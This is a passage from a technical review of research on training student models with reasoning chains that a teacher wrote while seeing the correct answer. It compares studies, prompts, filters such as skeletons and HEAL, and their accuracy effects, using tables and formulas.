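The answer-shown chains tended to state the gold answer near the start. Lee and colleagues measured this with an answer-first rate, the share of chains in which the answer appears within the first fifth of the reasoning. With pᵢ for the position of its first appearance in chain i, Lᵢ for the length of that chain's reasoning and N for the number of chains, it is

AFR = (1/N) Σ 1[ pᵢ / Lᵢ ≤ 0.2 ]

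The rate was about 47 percent for the answer-shown chains and 26 percent for the blind ones. The difference was greater at the very beginning.

| | Blind | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the first 5 percent of the reasoning | 13.3% | 41.9% |
| Median position of its first appearance | 59% of the way | 30% of the way |
| Median length of the reasoning, in characters | 24,700 | 18,200 |

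Most of the early answer-shown chains therefore gave the answer almost immediately, before there was room to work it out. In programming, 13.0 percent of the answer-shown chains copied a fragment of the reference program in the first fifth of their reasoning, compared with 1.3 percent of the blind chains.

Students trained on answer-shown chains picked up the habit of stating their answer early. On MATH-500, where no student sees an answer, Lee and colleagues looked for the student's own final answer in the early part of its reasoning. It appeared there in 48.7 percent of outputs after training on answer-shown chains and 36.5 percent after training on blind ones. Some of this difference arises because students trained on answer-shown chains write longer outputs, so an answer the same number of characters in counts as earlier. With a fixed window of characters, and only problems that the students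 solved, the gap narrows to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

The student trained on explanations written with the answer shown stated its final answer early in 74.2 percent of the problems it got wrong (46 of 62), compared with 44.7 percent of those it got right. It seems to have learned to state an answer first and then justify it, which works for a teacher with the correct answer in its prompt but not for a student that has to guess. Hard problems could also explain part of the pattern, because they lead to both more early guesses and more wrong answers.

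#### Failing to finish

Although this student was trained on shorter chains, its outputs at test time were longer, averaging 17,882 characters against 13,884 for the blind-trained student. 42 of its 500 outputs had unfinished reasoning or no readable final answer, compared with 4 for the blind-trained student. A plausible reason is that after producing an unsupported answer, the student continues generating text to reconcile it with its own calculations.

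The loss was greatest with an output limit of 8,000 tokens, but it was still between 15.6 and 16.6 points at 32,000. Most of it came from complete reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, rather than from unfinished outputs. In the pair of runs where one student solved 86 problems that the other missed, and the other solved 8 that the first missed, those counts were 51 and 7 among the problems that both had finished. These finished problems account for 44 of the net difference of 78.

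### Dividing the chains and deleting a line

To test whether stating the answer early causes the damage, Lee and colleagues divided the chains written with the answer shown into 438 that stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning and 497 that did not. They trained a student on each group. Because the groups cover different problems, they also trained one student per group on chains written for the same problems without the answer shown. The MATH-500 scores for one seed were as follows.

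| Problems | Blind chains | Answer-shown chains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an early answer in the answer-shown chain | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| The rest | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The difference-in-differences compares the gap between the two answer-shown students with the gap between the two blind ones, which removes any effect of the problems themselves:

(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2

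The figure averages 16.9 points over three seeds, ranging from about 12 to 21. Length cannot explain it, because the early-answer chains were longer than the others (21,400 characters against 18,300). The student trained on them also failed to give a readable answer on 15.4 percent of test problems, compared with less than 2 percent for the other three students.

The blind chains show that an early answer is not harmful in itself. For the first group of problems, 48.9 percent of the blind chains also stated the answer in the first fifth, and the student trained on them still scored 94.0. These were probably easy problems that the teacher solved quickly and then checked. A fifth of a long chain can hold several thousand characters, enough for a short derivation. Answers seem to hurt the student when no preceding work supports them, and an early position is only a rough sign of that.

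Lee and colleagues then made a much smaller change, deleting only the line where the gold answer first appeared in each of the 438 early-answer chains. That line was typically 302 characters, or about 1.4 percent of the chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points, or 83 percent. This comparison uses the seed on which the unedited chains did worst, but using their three-seed average of 67.3 would still give a recovery of about 80 percent.

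The training loss may explain why deleting so little text has such a large effect. At most points in a chain, the student can learn to predict the next token from the reasoning before it. The deleted line comes before there is enough reasoning to predict it, so the student can lower its loss there only by learning to guess from the question. Without that line, most of what remains is a derivation that the student can imitate step by step.

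#### The same fault in medical diagnosis

In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher both the case history and the correct diagnosis, and told it to save the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning. The teacher's reasoning often included phrases such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on 18,388 of these explanations used such phrases in 33.9 percent of 2,000 test cases, although it did not have the diagnosis. In those cases, it named the wrong disease 89.1 percent of the time.

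When Singh and colleagues deleted these phrases from the training text, the student almost stopped writing them and its accuracy rose from 17.2 to 19.6 percent. The 2.4-point gain is statistically significant but small next to what Lee and colleagues gained by deleting a line. Singh and colleagues didn't train a student on explanations written without the answer in view, so their experiment measures only the harm from the phrases themselves. In the example they print, the phrase also comes late, after the symptoms, which may have left more of the reasoning intact.

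### Showing the answer and asking for an argument

The prompt in the main experiment did two things at once. It showed the answer, and it told the teacher to produce reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues separated these by changing the instruction while leaving the answer in view. The losses on MATH-500, relative to blind chains, were:

| Instruction accompanying the answer | Loss |
|---|---|
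| Give the reasoning that reaches this answer | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 4.3 |
| Neutral wording, first version | 1.3 |
| Neutral wording, second version | 0.7 |

Lee and colleagues describe the derive-first instruction as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, but their figures give 11.9 of 16.2 points, or 73 percent. The losses with neutral wording may be slightly understated, because those students trained with a memory-saving setup. In one run with that setup, a blind-trained student scored 96.2, compared with 95.1 without it. Measured against 96.2, the neutral prompts lowered scores by about 2.4 and 1.8 points. With either baseline, most of the loss came from asking the teacher to argue toward the answer.

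However, Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems without seeing the answer. With neutral wording, it may have solved them as usual and used the answer as a check. It could not do this on problems it can't solve alone, which are the ones where a pipeline most needs the answer. So the result does not show that neutral wording is safe for those problems.

#### When the prompt contains a full solution

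Students can lose a lot of accuracy even when the teacher isn't asked to justify a given answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (March 2026) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a full correct solution, including its chain of thought, and asked it to "correctly solve the original question". A student trained on 800 correct responses written this way scored 65.5 percent on MATH-500, compared with 90.9 percent for a student trained on 800 correct responses written without the solution. On AIME 2024, the scores were 20.2 and 51.0 percent.

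Kim and colleagues attribute this to a loss of expressions of uncertainty. They counted words such as "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check", which often mark the point where a reasoning model reconsiders. The table shows what the model wrote on 100 hard problems with different amounts of help.

| In the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
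| Solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

One plausible explanation is that a model that can see the full solution doesn't need to hesitate or explore, and a student that copies its confident style loses the habit of catching its own mistakes. But the guided responses in the training set were also about a sixth as long as the blind ones, and the comparison didn't control for length. Lee and colleagues' experiment did, but only for a length difference of about a quarter, so it can't show whether length explains the loss here.

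The loss of uncertainty is a poor explanation for most of what Lee and colleagues found, because deleting one line from a chain restored most of the accuracy without adding any hesitation. The two experiments probably involve different faults, an unsupported answer in one and a compressed copy of a solution in the other.

In the middle row of the table, a short solution raised the share of correct responses from 30 to 78 percent while barely changing their length or hesitation. This suggests that pipelines could use a modest hint with a neutral instruction to help a teacher on problems it usually fails. However, Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison used only the two extremes, so it is not yet known whether such responses train a good student.

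#### A generator trained on real reasoning

Some weaker evidence indicates that reasoning written with the answer in view can even be better training material than the original. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to reconstruct, from a question and its final answer, the reasoning that a Qwen model had written before answering. The generator thus learned what such reasoning looks like from examples instead of an instruction. Wang then replaced the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 5,000 coding examples with the generator's text, leaving the answers unchanged. A 9-billion-parameter student improved from 64.6 to 68.3 percent on HumanEval+ and from 52.4 to 59.5 percent on MBPP+.

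These are single runs, and Wang offers such reasoning as a service. One of the students fell from 66.5 to 33.5 on HumanEval+ and rose back to 64.6 during training, so a difference of 3.7 points on that benchmark means little. The comparison also changes the writing style from one model's to another's. Wang thinks the student learns more easily from text in the style of its own model family, which could hide harm from showing the answer. With another synthesis method in the same test, whose chains often restated the answer without deriving it, the student scored 3.7 and 6.6 percent.

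### Answers shown only after a failure

Showing the answer only where attempts without it have failed, as STaR does, exposes the student to fewer bad chains. Lee and colleagues built a version of this for two models and compared training on only the correct chains written without the answer with training on those chains plus the ones written after seeing it.

| Model | Share of rescued chains | Blind chains only | With rescued chains | Loss |
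|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2 | 91.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2 | 90.7 | 1.5 |

The rescued chains lowered accuracy in both cases, even though they had passed the correctness filter and added problems the student would not otherwise have seen. If the loss were proportional to the share of answer-shown chains, the first model would have lost about 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest the new problems offset part of the loss.

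Qwen3-8B already scores 95 percent on MATH-500, so it has too little left to gain to be a good model for judging the benefits of a rescue. A weaker student on a harder test might gain more from the extra problems than it loses from the chains. The much weaker model in *STaR* gained from its rescues on CommonsenseQA, though that task needs little derivation.

Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, tested a milder form of rescue on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. When the teacher, DeepSeek V4, reached a wrong answer, they showed it the right one and asked it to update its reasoning. Three students with 3 to 4 billion parameters averaged 52.5 percent after training on the corrected chains and 51.6 percent after training on the teacher's unaltered ones. The advantage disappeared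 when the students had half as many thinking tokens (52.7 against 52.8 percent), and one of the three did slightly worse with corrections under both token limits. These differences are too small to show a benefit, but they give no sign of the harm Lee and colleagues measured.

### Which models lose most

Lee and colleagues repeated the self-training experiment with seven other reasoning models. They also compared each model's loss with the rise in its answer-first rate when its prompt contained the answer:

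ΔAFR = AFR (answer shown) − AFR (blind)

This requires only a sample of the model's chains, with no fine-tuning. The table orders the models by their loss on MATH-500.

| Model | ΔAFR | Blind chains | Answer-shown chains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
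| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

ΔAFR and lost accuracy have a correlation of 0.96 and a fitted slope of about one, so each extra point of ΔAFR goes with roughly one lost point of accuracy. Lee and colleagues predicted the losses for four models before evaluating the trained students. The predictions were 24.4, 17.4, 10.1 and 7.5 points, and the actual losses were 29.8, 17.6, 12.2 and 8.8. The predictions ranked the models correctly, and the one for Nemotron was very close, but all four were too low, and the stated margin of about 9 points either way is larger than the smallest predicted loss.

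The correlation is also based on only eight models. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99, and six of the eight results come from single training runs. Stronger models tended to lose more, but the relationship with ΔAFR remains after correcting for the model's accuracy before training.

The fit excludes a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise in answer-first rate. Its rise of 45.5 points implied a loss of 47.4. Both of its students fell below 5 percent accuracy, writing repetitive text until they reached the output limit. Because the student trained on blind chains failed too, the result neither supports nor contradicts the prediction, and the relationship remains untested for rises this large.

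#### How far the baselines can be trusted

One baseline is questionable. Lee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6 percent on MATH-500 before training, but Kim and colleagues measured 92.2 percent for the same model on the same test. The apparent ten-point gain from blind training may therefore reflect the test setup, for example if training taught the model to present its answers in the required format. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the comparison between the two students, since both took the same test, but it weakens the conclusion that answer-shown chains can leave a student better off than no training. In Lee and colleagues' results, that conclusion depends on this model.

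A comparison with stronger teachers supports that conclusion better. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, trained two students on text from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 and tested them on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Students trained on explanations of an answer scored lower than those trained on the teacher's reasoning in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.4 points. They still beat the untrained students in all 16, by 0.5 to 7.8 points. The losses are much smaller than those in Lee and colleagues' main experiment. But the answers being explained seem to be the teacher's own first attempts, not gold labels, so the experiment is related to Lee and colleagues' but doesn't replicate it.

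#### From one model to another

Distillation normally uses a teacher and a student of different sizes or families, and showing the teacher the answer hurts the student in this setting too. A Qwen3-8B student trained on chains from Llama-Nemotron-8B scored 14.8 points lower when the teacher had seen the answer. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the score fell by 10.2 points, from 93.0 to 82.8. Cutting the GLM chains written without the answer to the length of their answer-shown counterparts lowered the score only to 90.9.

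The evidence is weakest for a small student learning from a larger teacher. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on chains from Qwen3-8B, lost 6.9 points on average, but the losses across three seeds were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0. Training on the blind chains also lowered its accuracy, from 92.6 to 85.7. Fine-tuning was evidently unstable at this size, and three runs are too few to separate that instability from the effect of showing the answer.

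All the mathematical training problems come from the same source, and some of the training sets are very small. The first Qwen3-1.7B comparison in the table used about 200 matched pairs and showed a loss of 29.8 points. The loss was still 24.8 points with 807 pairs, so it was not limited to the smallest set. Pipelines that train on hundreds of thousands of examples from mixed sources could still behave differently.

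### Tasks without a measurable loss

The same Qwen3-8B students showed no difference beyond noise on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm affects tasks where the model has to build a derivation, not those where it selects an option. This would explain why early studies found little harm, since they relied heavily on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, where a student chooses between a few options and often needs only one relevant fact. Li and colleagues' students also answered without writing any reasoning. Magister and colleagues did use a mathematics test, but they compared training on chains written with the answer shown to training on bare answers. A student can gain a lot over bare answers and still learn less than it would have from chains written without the answer shown.

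It is less certain that the test's format is the reason. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in physics and chemistry, many of which require several steps of calculation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives Qwen3-8B a score of 62.0 percent on it with long reasoning and 39.3 without. In Lee and colleagues' test, the untrained model scored 41.9, so their students may also have answered with little or no reasoning. If so, the test could not have detected damage to their reasoning. The same doubt applies to *TraceForge*, where five students trained on very different chains scored within 1.6 points of each other on each of three multiple-choice tests, all taken without reasoning.

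Goncharov and colleagues ran a more direct test, because their students reasoned before choosing an option. Besides the corrected chains, they tried a training set in which the teacher was given the answer to every question and explained it. Students trained on this set did worse on MMLU-Pro than students trained on the teacher's ordinary reasoning. So this kind of training text can hurt a student even on multiple-choice questions, if the student has to reason before choosing.

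## Prompts and filters that loosen the explanation from the answer

When a pipeline must show the teacher the answer, its designers can try to limit how much the answer shapes the rationale by changing the instructions, withholding the answer until an attempt has failed, or discarding the rationales that depend on the answer most. Peng and colleagues measured how different instructions affect the rationale in a task where the "answer" is a complete chatbot reply. They took 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write and refine a reply to each. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, then wrote reasoning that could have led to each reply.

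### Three measures of anchoring

Anchoring is their term for a rationale's dependence on the answer its writer could see. Lexical anchoring compares vocabulary:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min( n_r(w), n_a(w) ) / Σ idf(w) · n_a(w)

Both sums run over the answer's content words, excluding any that appear in the question. The counts n_r(w) and n_a(w) give how often word w occurs in the rationale and in the answer, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The score is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that appears in the rationale, so a rationale that paraphrases the whole answer can score close to zero.

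Trajectory anchoring compares a model's uncertainty with and without the answer, token by token:

A_traj = (1/T) Σₜ [ H(tₜ | q, t₍<ₜ₎) − H(tₜ | q, a, t₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here T is the length of the rationale and H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when many are plausible. A large gap means that the answer settles many of the choices in the rationale, which the student has to make without seeing the answer. To save computation, Peng and colleagues estimate the average from five points in each rationale, between 10 and 90 percent of the way through.

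The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the answer that the rationale removes.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer determines the text, and probabilistic anchoring measures how much the text reveals the answer. A rationale can score high on one and low on the other. For example, if a teacher writes its reasoning without seeing the answer and then appends a jumbled list of the answer's key terms, the list reveals a great deal about the answer, but the answer had no influence on most of the text.

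### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to forbid the teacher to reveal the solution it was given. The neutral prompt in this study asks for an explanation of the steps that lead to the solution. The suppression prompt adds an instruction, repeated three times, not to output or hint at any information from the solution. A stronger version includes a threat of punishment "by the Almighty Ruler".

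The table shows the average scores. Peng and colleagues rescaled them so that 0 is the score for reasoning written from the question alone and 50 is the median of the four methods.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Do not reveal it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

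Suppression slightly lowered vocabulary overlap but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5, an increase of about 10 percent in the entropy gap before rescaling.

Peng and colleagues explain the increase with psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, because checking for the thought keeps it in mind. Similarly, a model that must not reveal an answer may have to keep track of it at every word.

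The data only weakly support this explanation. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. On the first model, two other suppression prompts scored slightly below the neutral one. Peng and colleagues had made the same claim with an earlier measure, but the effect largely disappeared when they corrected its baseline. They replaced that measure because it was sensitive to text length.

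Even a reliable increase would not show that the model was monitoring itself. Trajectory anchoring describes the finished text, and text written to avoid stating an answer may be hard to predict for a reader who doesn't know the answer. The prompts also differ in more than the prohibition, since only the neutral one asks for "logical connections" between steps. Peng and colleagues list tests that could settle the question, such as measuring the model's attention to the answer as it writes, but leave them for later work.

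Research on prohibitions in general is also mixed. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest passages, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where the effect was minimal or reversed. But the instruction contains the forbidden word, so the word's recent appearance could explain part of the effect.

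Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for concepts in the internal activations of three models. The concepts were easiest to detect when the prompt asked for them, harder when it prohibited them, and hardest when it left them out. A teacher's neutral prompt already contains the answer, so the relevant comparison is between asking and prohibiting. Prohibiting the concepts made them harder to detect than asking for them did, which is the opposite of what the ironic explanation predicts.

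Prohibiting the answer is also different from asking for a derivation. When Lee and colleagues told their teacher to derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' own remedy is to have the teacher plan its reasoning in abstract terms before writing it. The teacher first reads the question and the answer and writes a skeleton, a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching) and a short description that should name an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full rationale, with one paragraph for each step.

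An invented skeleton for the strawberry question might read:

1. Planning: identify what the activity demands of the body.
2. Retrieval: recall which movements make the condition worse.
3. Inference: compare the two.
4. Summary: decide whether the person would enjoy it.

Nothing in this list gives away that the answer is "no", and a student could plausibly have produced it from the question.

The teacher still sees the answer in both phases, so the skeleton limits only part of its influence. With s for the skeleton and I for mutual information (the number of bits that one thing reveals about another), the total satisfies

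I(a; r | q) ≤ I(a; s | q) + I(a; r | q, s)

The first term on the right is the information that passes through the skeleton. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits per step, or 24 bits for eight steps, plus whatever the descriptions and the number of steps reveal. This is much less than a full chatbot reply can carry, but it can be enough to encode a short answer. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10 bits. The second term is the information that reaches the rationale directly, which the method does not limit.

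Skeletons lowered all three scores, as the table shows, but the rationales still depended heavily on which answer the teacher saw. Peng and colleagues swapped in a different answer, regenerated the rationales, and measured how much the content words changed. The score was 0.856 with skeletons and 0.903 with the neutral prompt. They did not try removing the answer after the first phase, which would show whether the second phase needs it.

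#### The distilled version

Teachers often ignore the format, leaving out tags or putting results into the skeleton, so the distilled version trains a teacher to follow the format. Qwen3-Max first writes reasoning for a set of questions and answers, and Qwen3-235B divides that reasoning into steps and turns each into a tag and a description. A teacher fine-tuned on these examples then writes skeletons and rationales for 100,000 other questions, and the student learns from those.

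The printed loss for the student includes the answer in its input:

L = −log P(s | q, a) − log P(r | q, a, s)

A student that has to work without the answer cannot use this input at test time. The formula fits the teacher's training better, so using it for the student is probably a mistake.

### What the students learned

In the main comparison, students trained on reasoning for 100,000 LMArena queries. In ArenaHard, a judge model rates replies to difficult user requests, while MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to earlier instructions and facts over a long conversation. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

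| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Suppression with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Suppression helped a little on ArenaHard and hurt on MultiChallenge, while the distilled skeletons did best on every test. Their lead over the neutral prompt on ArenaHard was 8.7 points for this student and 3.8 for Qwen3-32B. An ablation suggests that this lead came from the skeletons rather than from the teacher's extra training. When the specialised teacher mixed planning and reasoning instead of finishing the skeleton first, the ArenaHard score fell to 52.2, close to the neutral prompt's 50.8.

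Every trained version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original model on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Every method also lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME score, from 73.3 to at most 59.2, although distilled skeletons raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 64.1 to 65.2.

#### The fall on AIME

The drop from 70.0 to 33.3 can't establish that reasoning written with the answer in view teaches harmful habits, although Peng and colleagues present it as their most striking evidence for this. All five trained students learned from such reasoning, and the researchers did not give the same test to a student trained on reasoning written without the answer in view for the same queries.

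There are other plausible causes. The queries came from a chatbot site and included little competition mathematics, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The rationales in their anchoring analysis averaged only about 350 tokens, whereas the reasoning model that Kim and colleagues tested on hard mathematics problems wrote about 13,000. Four passes through 100,000 short examples could teach a student to stop reasoning early, regardless of who wrote them or what the writer knew. Fine-tuning can even remove a model's explicit reasoning, a problem that *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* examines. Lee and colleagues' matched pairs are much better evidence that the answer itself does damage, though they used different training data.

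#### Compared with blind reasoning

A smaller experiment by Peng and colleagues, with 16,000 queries, did include blind reasoning, but tested it only on ArenaHard. They compared the prompts with ordinary reasoning by a strong teacher, which either made one attempt per query or picked the best of its three attempts. They ran the comparison with two teachers.

| Training text | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi2.5 |
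|---|---|---|
| Blind, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Blind, best of three | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Answer shown, neutral prompt | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Answer shown, suppression | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Answer shown, skeleton | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Answer shown, distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Showing the answer with a neutral prompt was worse than not showing it, by 1.2 and 2.4 points. Prompted skeletons reversed this, but with Kimi2.5 they beat the best of three blind attempts by only 0.4 points, while the distilled version had a much larger lead. The comparison also partly favours the answer-shown methods, because they could build on replies refined over several rounds, while a blind attempt presumably ended in whatever reply the teacher reached. Better replies could raise an ArenaHard score without any improvement in the reasoning. A pipeline with excellent answers can therefore use them to do better on a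 chatbot test, but the study does not establish whether the same is true for mathematics.

### Repairing an attempt where it went wrong

Zhang and colleagues worked on mathematics problems with short answers, where the teacher's own attempts usually fail. Their method, HEAL, lets the teacher begin blind and shows it the answer only after a point where its uncertainty jumps. Let sₜ be step t of a failed attempt with L steps, and H(sₜ) the average entropy of the tokens in that step. The teacher starts again from

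t* = argmax { H(sₜ) − H(sₜ₋₁) : 1 < t < L/3 } − 1

which is the step just before the largest early increase. In an invented attempt of 15 steps, the search covers steps 2 to 4. If the entropies of the first four steps are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.3, the largest increase comes at step 4. The pipeline keeps steps 1 to 3 and asks the teacher to continue from there with the answer in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues search only the first third because early mistakes in setting up a problem tend to ruin everything that follows. The teacher therefore writes most of the repaired solution with the answer in view. HEAL protects only the opening from the answer's influence. Lee and colleagues found that stating the answer there did the most damage.

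*REWIND* (2026) provides independent evidence that uncertainty helps locate errors. It found that wrong solutions had higher average entropy than right ones on 88 percent of the MATH-500 questions where the two could be compared. It uses jumps in entropy to choose where a model should revise its own solution, without showing the model the answer. A pipeline could try this kind of repair first and use the answer only if it fails. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), which studies a different kind of training, suggests more caution about using the answer at uncertain points. It proposes that a student follow a teacher with access to the solution only when the student is confident, and move away from that teacher when uncertain, because exploration matters most there.

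### Filtering out sudden jumps

Many pipelines check only the surface of a rationale. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to infer explanations, has a teacher model justify the gold answer and accepts the result if it has the right format and ends in that answer (or, for code, passes the tests). *RoboPIN* (2026), which builds reasoning data for robots, also removes text with phrases like "based on the provided answer", but this misses rationales that use the answer without saying so. Lee and colleagues' filter on early answers goes further, though training on the chains that passed it still lowered the student's score by 8.6 points.

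*RoboPIN* also discards any reasoning that contains hesitations such as "wait". Kim and colleagues would consider this a mistake, since they link the loss of such words to lower accuracy. But *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that students improved when it removed the solutions that branched most often, using words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". Removing the longest solutions did not have the same effect. Given these conflicting results, hesitation is not a reliable sign of either good or bad reasoning.

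HEAL's filter looks instead for steps that are surprising and yet leave the answer almost certain. For each step it computes a suspicion ratio:

Rₜ = PPL(sₜ | q, s₍<ₜ₎) / [ −log P(a | q, s₍≤ₜ₎) + 0.01 ]

The numerator is perplexity, which is 1 for a step the teacher could predict perfectly and rises as the step becomes more surprising. The denominator is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Here are two invented steps from a solution whose answer is 36:

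| Step | Perplexity | Probability of the answer afterwards | Suspicion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine piece of algebra | 2 | 0.30 | 2 / (1.204 + 0.01) = 1.6 |
| "The total must therefore be 36" | 12 | 0.95 | 12 / (0.051 + 0.01) = 196 |

A solution's score is its highest ratio, excluding the last two steps, where stating the answer is normal. The pipeline then discards the worst-scoring 20 percent of solutions.

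The ratio depends on how certain the answer is after a step, not on how much the step changed that certainty. Suppose a solution has legitimately reached 36 and then checks it. A routine checking step with perplexity 1.5 and answer probability 0.99 gets a ratio of 75, far above the algebra's. The filter may therefore penalise long verification. It can also reject a true insight, because an insight is both surprising and decisive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk of discarding too much.

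GPT-5.4 judged 30 solutions from each group. It found invalid reasoning or shortcuts in 8 of the repaired solutions sampled before filtering, 3 of those that passed the filter, and 1 of those the teacher wrote without seeing the answer. It found such faults in 17 of the rejected solutions, so the filter removes flawed solutions more often than chance would but also discards many acceptable ones. These rates are rough because each group had only 30 solutions.

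#### HEAL's results

The teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the training problems were 919 questions from past AIME exams. The pipeline sampled 30 blind solutions to each, written without the answer in the prompt. If fewer than 15 were right, it sampled 30 more with the answer in the prompt. If at most one was right, it also generated 20 repairs for each of 10 failed attempts. Students trained first on the blind solutions, then added those written with the answer in the prompt, and finally added the repairs.

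To make the test fair, Zhang and colleagues ran a blind sampling baseline with the same number of generations per problem, up to 260 for the hardest ones, all produced without the answer. The table shows average accuracy over MATH-500, two years of AIME, OlympiadBench (competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student | Untrained | 30 blind samples | Blind, matched cost | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
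| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.6 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.1 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 60.9 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

HEAL beat the matched baseline by 7.8, 6.1 and 2.8 points. Extra blind samples helped much less, which supports the claim that the teacher can't solve some problems without a hint.

Some of the advantage comes from the order of training, since the matched baseline did not use HEAL's three stages. The ablations on the 14-billion-parameter student help separate the contributions of HEAL's parts. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on the five tests.

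| Version | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Repairs start at a random step | 56.1 | 50.2 |
| All data mixed, no stages | 54.7 | 43.3 |
| No local repairs | 54.4 | 42.3 |
| No suspicion filter | 54.2 | 42.1 |

Without the stages, HEAL scored 54.7, and its lead over the matched blind baseline fell from 7.8 points to 3.6. Starting repairs at a random step added an average of 1.7 points over making no local repairs, and choosing the step by entropy added another 2.8. On AIME 2024, random repairs added more than choosing the step did, 7.9 points compared with 3.8, or about one problem out of 30 for the latter.

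These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that rescued solutions lower accuracy. Differences between the students can explain much of this, because HEAL's had much more left to learn than Lee and colleagues' main student. Even without the filter, the 14-billion-parameter student outperformed the matched baseline. The experiments also make different comparisons. HEAL shows that a hinted solution can be better than no solution for a hard problem, while Lee and colleagues show that it is worse than a blind solution to the same problem.

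### More dependence or less

Contrastive decoding favours words that the answer makes more probable, while Peng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues try to avoid text that depends on the answer too much. Both aims can be reasonable, because a good rationale has to meet two conditions. As a description of the ideal training text, the formula from the first section is useful again:

P(r | q, a) ∝ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

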